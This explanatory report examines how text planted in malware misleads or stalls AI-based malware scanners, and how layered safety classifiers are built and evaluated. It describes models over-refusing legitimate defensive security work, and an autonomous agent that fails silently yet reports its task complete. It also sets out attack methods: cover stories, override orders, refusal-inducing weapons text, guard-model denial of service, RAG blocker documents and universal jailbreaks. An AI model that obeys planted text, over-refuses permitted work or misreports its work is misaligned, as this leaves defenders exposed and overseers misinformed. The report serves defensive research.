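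The researchers made 23 versions of each script, with 1 to 1,000 comments in one of five languages. They made 18,400 calls to seven models. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes four as "non-frontier", meaning fast and cheap, and three as "frontier", meaning the most capable available. For each call, the researchers recorded whether the model judged the script malicious, how confident it was, and whether it failed to give a verdict.

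The comments worked best on one of the cheap models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 100 scripts, a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged over the seven models, detection fell from 67.3% at baseline to 53.3% in the conditions that most favoured the attacker. The models already missed about a third of the malicious scripts without the comments, and the comments made them miss roughly another seventh.

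Heavy repetition made the planted text easier for most of the models to detect. At the highest number of comments, one cheap model classified 91% of the scripts as malicious, and a frontier model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76%. When the comments made up a large part of a file, average detection reached 99%. But another cheap model detected fewer scripts with comments than without them, and the number of comments made almost no difference to its detection rate.

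In an earlier round of the same research, the comments seemed mostly to backfire. Cloudflare gave the models extracts of about 1,500 words, and most of the cheap models became more likely to flag them. The later results came from much longer texts, usually the whole script, so a test on short extracts can give the wrong idea of how a scanner handles complete files.

Every script in the experiment was malicious, so the 99% figure doesn't show how many harmless scripts the models would have flagged. False positives are a practical concern because one model's detection rate rose by 14 percentage points when the comments were in Russian, which it treated as a sign of social engineering. The same model might flag a harmless script because its comments are in Russian.

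Cloudflare also excluded replies in the wrong format from its figures on how much of a file the comments occupied. At the highest volumes, two frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals. In an invented example, a model gives no verdict on 20 of 100 malicious scripts and detects 90% of the other 80. Its reported detection rate is 90%, but a fail-open scanner, which lets files through when it gets no verdict, would block only 72 of the 100. Cloudflare warns that an attacker could defeat a scanner by preventing a verdict as well as by changing one.

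File size mattered more than the comments. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. Cloudflare gives two explanations: the malicious code lay outside the part the model received, and harmless code diluted it. The 12–18% figure doesn't show how much each contributed, because no model could accept more than 2.8 megabytes, so none received the whole of a file over 3 megabytes. Large scripts may also contain different kinds of abuse from small ones, which could explain part of the gap.

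Cloudflare tested claims of innocence, not weapons text, so its figures do not carry over directly to Hades or GuardBreaker. Heavy repetition of those claims often helped the defender because a model that treats them as suspicious can still report the script as malicious. Weapons text may instead trigger a safety filter that stops the model, which then can't report the script as malicious.

### Orders and cover stories

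Planted text can also contain a direct instruction to the model. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample that included an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The instruction failed against some of the models the researchers tried, and the sample looked more like an experiment than finished malware.

Newer models seem to resist direct orders better than they resist a plausible lie. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false cover story to malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs did. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of the 50 unaltered programs malicious. With the cover story, it judged 30 of those 35 harmless. Direct orders did not change any of the 35 verdicts to harmless.

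OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the cover story better. They often kept their original verdict but reported less confidence in it, and in other cases they moved a program to a less serious category. A security team that examines the most serious alerts first might then reach the malware late or not at all. The attack worked less often on Linux programs, where Gemini judged 16 of 40 harmless.

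Choi and colleagues then told the model to verify claims before relying on them. This roughly halved the number of harmless verdicts, but the model still judged 42.9% of the malicious programs harmless.

They also found that Windows Defender, an ordinary antivirus program, missed 10 of 39 altered programs that it had previously detected. The researchers attribute the misses to changes in the files' structure, so an effect on a language model may not come entirely from the meaning of the added text. Testing a version with meaningless text of the same length would help separate the two causes.

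A single figure for "planted text" can mislead, because orders and cover stories produce different results. On the same files and the same model, one kind never produced a harmless verdict and another did in 86% of cases. Weapons text is not much like either, because it doesn't need to persuade the model of anything.

### Does alarming text make models refuse to analyse code?

The most direct evidence comes from *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small study of Claude Opus 4.6. Guzmán Lorenzo put several kinds of misleading text into a harmless program that draws a network as an animated diagram. One version contained CBRN text, and another combined it with legal threats and false comments. The model analysed both without refusing. In all seven tests of text that had no function in the program, it identified the text as unused code or prompt injection.

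This result is evidence against the idea that weapons words in a comment automatically stop a current model, but it comes from a single run of each version. If the CBRN text caused a refusal half the time, two runs would both pass a quarter of the time. The program was harmless, so the study didn't test what happens when weapons text and real malware occur together, as they did in Hades. Guzmán Lorenzo ran the tests between March and April 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5, which has much stricter biology safeguards.

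Code that behaved like malware had a stronger effect than the CBRN text. When Guzmán Lorenzo added readable functions for tasks such as collecting passwords, Opus 4.6 refused in all three runs, and so did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a single trial where he had obfuscated the code (rewritten it to be hard to follow), the same functions didn't cause a refusal, and the model analysed them in full.

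The wording of the analyst's question also mattered. Guzmán Lorenzo gave parts of a harmless program misleading names, then asked Opus 4.6 to make the program readable. The model refused in zero of five runs when he asked only for that, and in five of five when he presented the task as security work. An LLM scanner's prompt is always about security, so the prompt itself may cause refusals that an operator would blame on the file.

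Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals in the repeated runs by searching replies for phrases such as "I won't" and words such as "malware", so a reply that warned about malware and then completed the analysis could have counted as a refusal. He checked ten replies by hand, including some from the security-work condition, and agreed with the automatic count each time. He designed, ran and scored the experiments himself, and no one else has repeated them.

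*Acoda* (2026), a study of ways to protect legitimate code from analysis by language models, reports that alarming text can cause refusals. The researchers added conspicuous warnings about a security flaw to ten code samples and collected 30 replies from each of two small code models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. Each model refused in some replies, but in fewer than half. These models are far less capable than those in Guzmán Lorenzo's study, and the warnings concerned software flaws rather than weapons, so the result shows only that such refusals are possible.

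Models also refuse security work when nobody has planted any text. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 43.8% of defenders' requests for help with system hardening (making a computer system harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis, a task that shares few words with attacks.

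The study also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. It concludes that a request's closeness in meaning to harmful content explains refusals better than individual keywords do. This is compatible with the earlier findings that single words can matter, because an alarming word changes what a request appears to mean.

Because of these background refusals, a test must also measure how often the model refuses the same files without the planted text. If a model refused 40% of files containing a weapons comment and 34% of the same files without it, the comment would account for only 6 of those 40 percentage points.

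Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* summarises a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work. Higher reasoning settings, which make a model do more work before it answers, sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. Two scanners built on the same model but with different settings could therefore have different refusal rates.

### Safeguards that block legitimate requests

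Before malware authors tried weapons text, researchers had shown that an attacker could make a safeguard block legitimate requests. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of them. They call this a denial-of-service attack, which is any attack that makes a service unusable for its users.

For that result, the attacker needed access to the guard model's parameters and a way to add text to the user's requests. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3 and get its parameters, but a malware author who wants to stop a scanner built on a closed commercial model doesn't have that access. The test requests were also ordinary questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, not suspicious files. The 97% shows how badly a safeguard can fail when conditions favour the attacker, but it isn't an estimate for Hades or GuardBreaker.

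In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a language model along with the user's question. This is closer to malware scanning, because an honest person asks the question but somebody else may have written the documents.

*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studied "blocker" documents, which an attacker adds to the collection a system searches to stop the model from answering a particular question. The system retrieved them for the targeted questions more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated ones. These figures measure only whether the documents reached the model. A malware author doesn't need this step, because the scanner gives the file to the model.

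*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) found that the attack worked significantly less well on the newest safety-trained models. The paper presents a different blocking attack, so its researchers had a reason to show the old one's weaknesses, but a decline after two years of new models is plausible.

They argue that developers now train their models to avoid similar categories of risk, so text that stops one model may also stop others that the attacker has never tested. They don't conclude that forced refusals are disappearing. If their argument is right, a scanner's operator can't assume that a second company's model will fail independently of the first. The earlier comparison of sensitive words only partly supports this argument, since the models shared some highly sensitive words but otherwise ranked words quite differently.

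Harmful text can cause refusals even if nobody designed it to. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless and harmful questions about medicine, chemistry and general subjects with retrieved documents, some containing harmful material. Models refused some harmless questions because of the documents, and the size of the effect depended on the model, the subject, and the amount and arrangement of harmful text.

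This experiment is closer to the situation in Hades than the tests of false innocence are, because the user's question was harmless and the alarming material came from elsewhere. But it didn't include software that decides whether to block a file, so it didn't measure how often a refusal would let malware through.

### The results side by side

The figures in the table measure different outcomes, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean the planted text was more effective there.

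| Source | What the researchers planted or studied | What they measured | Result | What remains untested or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetterman | Text aimed at AI analysis, from four malware families | Outcomes that favoured the attacker | About 35% of runs for the best techniques | How much of the effect came from refusals |
| Cloudflare | Comments claiming that malicious scripts were harmless | Detection by seven models | A fall from 90% to 67% for the weakest model; heavy repetition often raised detection | Weapons text, and harmless scripts with the same comments |
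| Choi and colleagues | False cover stories in malicious programs | Changes in verdict | Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 30 of 35 malicious verdicts to harmless | Weapons text, and newer Gemini models |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | CBRN text in a harmless program | Refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 | No refusals in two versions, with one run of each | Repeated runs, real malware and other companies' models |
| *Acoda* | Warnings about a security flaw | Refusals by two small code models | Fewer than half of 30 replies from each model | Weapons text, and current large models |
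| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Nothing planted; ordinary requests from defenders | Refusals | 34.3% for malware analysis | How much planted text would add |
| Zhang, Xiong and Mao | Text designed to trigger a guard model | Legitimate requests blocked | More than 97% on Llama Guard 3 | Malware scanners built on closed models |
| *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* | Blocker documents of the 2024 type | Effectiveness on newer models | A significant decline | Whether the decline extends to weapons text in code |
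| Maskey and colleagues | Harmful text among retrieved documents | Refusals of harmless questions | More refusals, depending on the model | Code, and what a scanner does after a refusal |

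## How can a filter tell a mention of a weapon from a request for one?

A question about how the Manhattan Project enriched uranium shares most of its words with a request for help enriching it. To tell them apart, a filter needs other evidence, such as the rest of the sentence, the model's reply, the user's other conversations or proof of the user's profession. Collecting this evidence takes more computing power or human work than a word search, so developers often do it only for texts that a simpler check has flagged.

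### A fast check followed by a slower one

In a two-stage filter, or cascade, a fast first stage checks every text, and a slower second stage checks only the texts that the first one flags. The first stage doesn't block anything by itself, so its developers can set a low threshold for flagging. If it flags a harmless text and the second stage clears it, the mistake only uses some extra computation.

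Let s₁ be the share of dangerous texts that the first stage flags, and f₁ the share of harmless texts that it flags. Let s₂ and f₂ be the same shares for the second stage, counting only the texts that reach it. For the whole cascade:

share caught = s₁ × s₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

In an invented example, the first stage flags 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. The second stage flags 96% of the dangerous requests that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. A million requests, 10 of them dangerous, would then pass through the cascade like this:

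| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.9 | 50,000 |
| Also flagged by the second stage | 9.5 | 500 |

The cascade catches as many dangerous requests as the single filter in the earlier base-rate example and raises half as many false flags, but only about one in fifty of its flags is correct.

The cascade also saves computing power. If the first stage uses a third as much per text as the second, the total is 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, or 38% of the computing power needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 87% of that total, so the developers would save most by making it more efficient.

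The second stage can't catch a dangerous request that the first stage missed. Its false-positive rate is also easy to underestimate, because the harmless texts that reach it are the ones that look dangerous. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary texts may wrongly flag a much larger share of these. If it has learned the same shortcut as the first stage, it will clear very few of them.

### A word list with a classifier behind it

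In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a language model's training data to remove texts related to biological threats, so that the model would never learn the material. The first stage was a word list. To build it, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky subjects, and 6,178 terms remained after further checks. Documents containing two or more of these terms went to a second stage, a classifier trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, including general biology papers as harmless examples.

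The list flagged 8.42% of the web documents in the main training data. In tests, it caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 58% of its flags were correct in one test and 44% in a harder one. The harder test's figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in that test.

That rate is so high because the test contained many difficult cases. About a third of the harmless documents were web pages that the list had already flagged, and many of the others were biology papers. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", which are common in harmless research.

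O'Brien and colleagues also applied both stages to a smaller, more scientific collection used in the last phase of training. The list flagged 9.36% of these documents, and the filter removed 4.96% of the collection. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, even with a threshold of only 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed 2.02% of the collection.

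A low threshold is easier to justify here than in a chatbot, because a false positive only removes one document from an enormous collection. When the researchers used the list alone in the main training phase and both filter stages in the last, the model scored 33.99% on a multiple-choice test of risky biology, compared with 42.97% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The filtering did little visible harm to general performance, as the filtered model averaged 57.88% on general tests and the unfiltered model 56.05%. Even when the researchers used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

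The classifier can't process a long document all at once, so the filter splits it into parts and applies the maximum rule from the discussion of padding. The classifier assesses only what kind of knowledge a document contains. O'Brien and colleagues didn't need to distinguish a mention from a request, because a training document isn't a request from a user.

### OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity monitors

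A chatbot's filter needs to distinguish a mention of a weapon from a request for one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes a two-stage filter for biology and cybersecurity. First, fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns either subject. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to a language model trained to reason about safety. This model decides which category in a list of threats, if any, the reply belongs to, and blocks high-risk replies.

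A student's question about how viruses mutate would therefore reach the second stage because of its subject, and should pass there because the answer isn't in a high-risk category. The two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, have additional classifiers that monitor the model's internal states as it writes. When one of these classifiers flags a reply, the system pauses the reply until a separate check confirms or rejects the flag.

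On a set of difficult test cases, the cascade caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material. For biology, it caught 87.7% when judged on prompts alone and 89.7% when judged on replies alone. Both are below the combined 94.8%, which suggests that each check catches some cases the other misses.

OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate alongside these results, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitors block. A high catch rate in a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found general ways around the cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

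OpenAI does report over-refusal by the models themselves, tested without the monitors. On harmless requests involving advanced biology, GPT-5.4 avoided over-refusal in 69.6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 98.9%. On the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol. Sol is much less likely than GPT-5.4 to refuse these harmless requests, but the monitors may still block its answers.

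### Training on permitted and forbidden examples

Adding farm bulletins about anthrax to the invented training collection described earlier reduced the weight of "anthrax" to zero. Anthropic's researchers apply the same principle on a large scale in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted kinds include explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden kinds include ways to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

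A language model generates questions and answers for both lists. The researchers then translate and rephrase them, and add known tricks for getting around safeguards. Because chemical vocabulary occurs in both permitted and forbidden examples, the classifier can't rely on it as heavily. The researchers consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply if the score exceeds the threshold, so it can let a harmless opening through and still block what follows.

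The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for normal use. But participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject, and none found one that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

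For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. They tested it on chemical weapons:

- **Attacks blocked:** more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.
- **Extra refusals:** 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.
- **Extra computing cost:** 23.7%.

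With a constitution that covered all CBRN weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. That rate is an average, and it differs between users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more on chemistry questions, so a chemist would get more of them than a typical user.

They first limited the increase in false positives to at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks within those limits. This is almost the reverse of the pessimistic rule described earlier, which puts no limit on false positives.

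### Judging the question and the answer together

Separate input and output classifiers each miss part of the context. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words. The reply then seemed harmless to an output classifier that didn't have the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute than the pair. To reduce this, the researchers added a first stage that uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. By the calculation used above, the first stage would account for 0.33 of a total of 0.43, or 77% of the compute, which matches the share they report.

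They then replaced that first stage with a linear probe, which adds up weighted numbers from the guarded model's internal states. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, much as Google DeepMind averaged over ten in its tests. They also gave the most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest, so a high score in a harmless text led to a large correction.

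When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange. The system then combines the two sets of log-odds:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33. The probe alone would have given 0.88. A strong enough classifier score can reverse the probe's verdict, but the probe's score still affects the result.

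Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the normal service. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them. Overall, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

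| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refused slightly more real queries than the two before it. The probe may be partly responsible, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The evidence that the final system is also the safest is weak, because the four systems' vulnerability rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and one more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate.

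The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the year before, which exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a sample of conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. In the newer paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. These rates include correct refusals, so they aren't false-positive rates.

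OpenAI's first stage identifies a subject, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A straightforward question about a vaccine should therefore always reach OpenAI's second stage, but it doesn't have to reach Anthropic's.

An exchange classifier assesses the prompt by itself before the model begins to reply, which can cause problems in malware scanning. If an analyst submits a file with a planted weapons request, the classifier may stop the exchange before the model writes the harmless report that would have shown what the analyst wanted. The attack tests don't show how often this happens, because the participants were trying to obtain weapons information and had no reason to cause refusals.

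### What other conversations can add

Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows why good test results still need checking against real conversations. In the synthetic test described earlier, it missed 5.2% of the weapons queries and made no other errors. Anthropic also reports that 96.2% of all the classifier's labels were correct, so we can estimate how many of the prompts were harmless.

The misses therefore made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts must have been weapons queries (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). If the test used just over 300 prompts, as FedScoop reported, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no errors on those 80, the true false-positive rate could be almost 4%, by the 3/n rule given earlier.

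The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic began using it on a percentage of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The NNSA's indicators were meant to separate weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy. But real conversations were more varied than the synthetic examples, and a sudden news story can prompt many conversations of a kind the test hardly covered.

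Anthropic corrected these errors by reviewing several flagged conversations together, a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. A single question about a country's nuclear programme may be hard to judge, but a group of similar questions during an international crisis suggests an interest in the news. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations the classifier wrongly flagged or how many of these errors the method corrected, so the case shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

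The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This confirms that it worked on live traffic, but the staff had written those prompts to be concerning, which probably made the prompts easier to recognise than a careful attacker's.

Reviewing several conversations together works better for monitoring than for immediate blocking. An investigator can wait until enough related conversations have accumulated, but a user who has just asked a question needs an answer within seconds.

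Other conversations can also count against a user. OpenAI may send an account that passes certain risk thresholds for closer automated review, and sometimes human review. It can then restrict the account, suggest the user apply for special access, or ban the user. This helps find someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. It could also cause problems for a malware analyst who regularly submits files containing weapons requests, unless the reviewers recognise where the text came from.

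### Alternatives to a refusal

Even with more context, it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb, as Axios noted when Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier. Developers can reduce the harm of mistaking one for the other by doing something milder than refusing.

One option is to give a partial answer. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", training that focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of classifying the user's intent as good or bad. The model can answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous, so it doesn't have to decide whether a virology student is telling the truth. The general answer may be all the student needs, but it helps a specialist who needs the missing details little more than a refusal would.

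GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, continues this approach. OpenAI claims that it handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra still withholds answers on sensitive subjects. In a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, it scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, a difference of 16 questions.

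OpenAI chose the subject of those 16 questions for its connection with biological threats, and it trains its models to withhold some dual-use help, so the questions aren't evidence of over-refusal. They also don't contradict OpenAI's claim about harmless requests. But a vaccine researcher might need some of the same information, and a filter based only on the danger of the answer would not make an exception for her.

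Another option is to have a less capable model answer, as Anthropic did with its fallback for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but can inconvenience harmless users. It therefore lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, choose whether to retry a request with a less capable model. That helps little with work that only the stronger model can do, and professionals often choose the stronger model for such work.

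Developers can also relax the safeguards for people with a legitimate reason to ask, but users can easily fake a stated reason. In October 2026, The National reported that the research group Tech Against Terrorism had obtained usable answers in 16.9% of cases when the user claimed to be a safety researcher, compared with just under 2% when the user declared a terrorist aim.

Both companies therefore check claims before relaxing their safeguards. Anthropic uses its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is open to organisations, and OpenAI considers both the institution and the intended use. Individuals who verify their identity can also join its Trusted Access for Cyber, which covers malware analysis and other defensive work. OpenAI continues to monitor members of both programmes and doesn't permit the most dangerous assistance.

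The difference in access can be substantial. OpenAI noted that Astra's published results on tests of developing attacks from known software vulnerabilities reflected special access called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration. A security researcher with an ordinary account shouldn't expect the same performance.

Verification works well for a biologist because the company can check who she is and she writes her own questions. A malware analyst can also prove who he is, but the files he submits come from strangers, and anything they planted in those files reaches the model through his verified account.

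## What should a scanner do when its model refuses?

A refusal is a reason to examine the file more closely. ESET's report on GuardBreaker, which ITmedia dates to 10 September 2026, advises that a missing answer should trigger further checks and that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Fetterman's rule is that a scanner should always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

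Both rules follow from the fact that a file's author controls its contents. A scanner needs both. A safety filter can stop a model even if the model ignores every planted instruction, and a scanner that handles refusals well can still accept a false verdict that a file is clean.

### Recording refusals as their own outcome

When a classifier stops Claude, Anthropic sends the calling program a "refusal" marker, a short explanation and usually a policy category. A refusal that the model writes itself has none of these. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* shows programmers how to detect other causes of missing replies, including length limits, rate limits and server faults. A scanner can retry after a server fault, but sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal.

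A scanner should accept a verdict only if the reply ended normally and gives the verdict in a fixed format, and it should record everything else as "no verdict". This is safer than relying on recognising each refusal signal, because suppliers signal refusals in such different ways. The fixed format prevents an apology in ordinary prose from passing as an analysis. The normal ending matters because a model might write "benign" before a classifier stops it. The scanner should also record how much of the file it sent, since a model can give a complete verdict on a file whose malicious part it never received.

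If a scanner examines many files in one conversation, a refusal could also prevent it from getting verdicts on every later file. Anthropic tells programmers that refusals will continue unless they remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Each file therefore needs its own conversation.

Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026) lists four refusal categories: "cyber", "bio", developing competing models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A "bio" refusal is strange for a password manager and suggests planted text, but it is less strange for a bioinformatics package, the kind of software Hades infected. None of the four categories covers nuclear weapons, so a refusal caused by text like GuardBreaker's might arrive without a useful label.

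A scanner that keeps careful records can still miss vague answers, because no field in a reply identifies them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* counted generic guidance without usable details as a form of refusal. The paper also warns that an autonomous security agent may fail silently and report its task complete. A refusal can also contain a verdict, which a scanner would lose if it stored only "refused". When Guzmán Lorenzo put realistic malware in partly obfuscated code, Claude Opus 4.6 classified the whole file as malware and refused to read further.

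### Separating the file from the instructions

The simplest way to separate the analyst's instructions from the file's contents is to put the instructions in the part of the input reserved for the operator, mark where the file begins and ends, and tell the model that everything between the marks is untrusted. This should make the model less likely to mistake a request planted in the file for the analyst's. However, ESET cautions that current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. Choi and colleagues' instruction to verify claims also helped only partly.

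A separate classifier still receives the contents of a marked file, and it may stop the analysis even if the main model would have treated the comment as evidence. To prevent that, the scanner has to keep the comment out of the model's input.

A parser (a program that works out the structure of code) can do this by removing comments. Code slicing goes further by keeping only the code that matters for security. Taint-based slicing follows data through a program, for example from a stored password to a command that sends it over the internet, and gives the model only the code along that path. According to *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025), an earlier version of the method substantially improved precision and efficiency on PyPI packages. The paper tests the method on npm packages with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and compares it with cutting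 the code into pieces.

The researchers wanted slicing to reduce the code the model has to process, but a slice should also leave out most planted comments, because no data flows through a comment. It can't leave out text that the program uses, such as a message stored in a variable, or misleading names for parts of the program. Slicing also needs readable code. The Hades payload stored its malicious code as a long array of character codes, which the program decoded when it ran, so a slicer would have found only the wrapper until somebody decoded the rest. A scanner that discards comments loses evidence, so it should keep a copy of them for a separate text search.

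Operators might also tell the model that the work is authorised to prevent refusals, but in *Defensive Refusal Bias* this appeared to increase them. The paper analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Users may mention authorisation mainly when a request already looks suspicious, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the authorisation claims from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claims seem to have contributed.

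The study used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer models may react differently. An operator can check by running the same files with and without the sentence about authorisation.

### Checks that work without the model

A sandbox is an isolated computer on which analysts can run a suspicious file and watch what it does. A comment about nuclear weapons has no effect there. If the file searches for passwords and sends them to an unknown server, that is good evidence of malice whether or not a model has refused.

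Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president of artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that AI analysis needs backing from reputation systems, heuristics (rules of thumb about suspicious features) and human experts. He added that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. The Hades packages support his point, since a simple rule could have detected the unusual upload tool that Raj noticed.

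These checks have gaps too. Rules based on known malware miss new code, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects analysis tools. ESET warns that attackers could also use file types that only their own software can process. If an AI agent runs unpackers or similar tools on a file, attackers may hijack those tools to run the malware, so the agent should also work inside a sandbox.

A scanner can run the inexpensive checks first and use the model only for files they can't settle. It should still run the other checks when the model classifies a file as harmless. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested how well 13 models detect malicious packages and find the lines responsible, using 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages. It recommends using language models as a first step, to flag suspicious packages for human review, and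 advises against relying on them to identify what a malicious package does.

### Asking a second model

A second model can help when a refusal comes from one supplier's strict safeguards. Anthropic offers an automatic fallback to another Claude model, and Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model that the organisation controls. The second model should receive the original file in a new conversation, without the first model's refusal.

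The benefit of a second model depends on how often both models refuse the same files. Suppose each refuses half of the files that contain planted text. If their refusals are independent, both refuse a quarter of the files. If the second refuses 90% of the files the first refused, both refuse 45%, and the second model helps very little. An operator therefore has to measure the overlap on real samples, even when the models come from different companies.

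Fallback also creates a new weakness, because a file's author can influence which model judges the file by making the first one refuse. The second model may be less capable and easier to mislead with a cover story, so its "benign" verdict shouldn't clear a refused file without support from a static or behavioural check. A "malicious" verdict from either model can be enough to hold the file, though this will hold more harmless files than relying on a single model would.

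### Treating planted text as evidence of malice

Programmers rarely have an honest reason to tell a malware scanner that their code needs no analysis. A scanner can therefore run an ordinary text search for such claims, as Talos does, and treat a match as a sign of malice.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 packages are malicious, and 5 of those contain text meant to stop or mislead an AI system. If 5 harmless packages contain similar text, a package with the text has a 50% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.2% for an average package. That is easily enough to justify a review. The absence of such text is very weak evidence that a package is harmless, because 15 of the 20 malicious packages don't contain any.

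Some harmless packages contain text addressed to AI systems, and many software projects include instructions for AI coding assistants. A reader's comment on Schneier's post mentions an open-source developer whose code contained a ban on use by AI, followed by a destructive instruction to any AI that read it. The search should therefore distinguish ordinary coding instructions from attempts to influence a security verdict, and a match should lead to further checks instead of an automatic block.

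### Passing, reviewing or blocking refused packages

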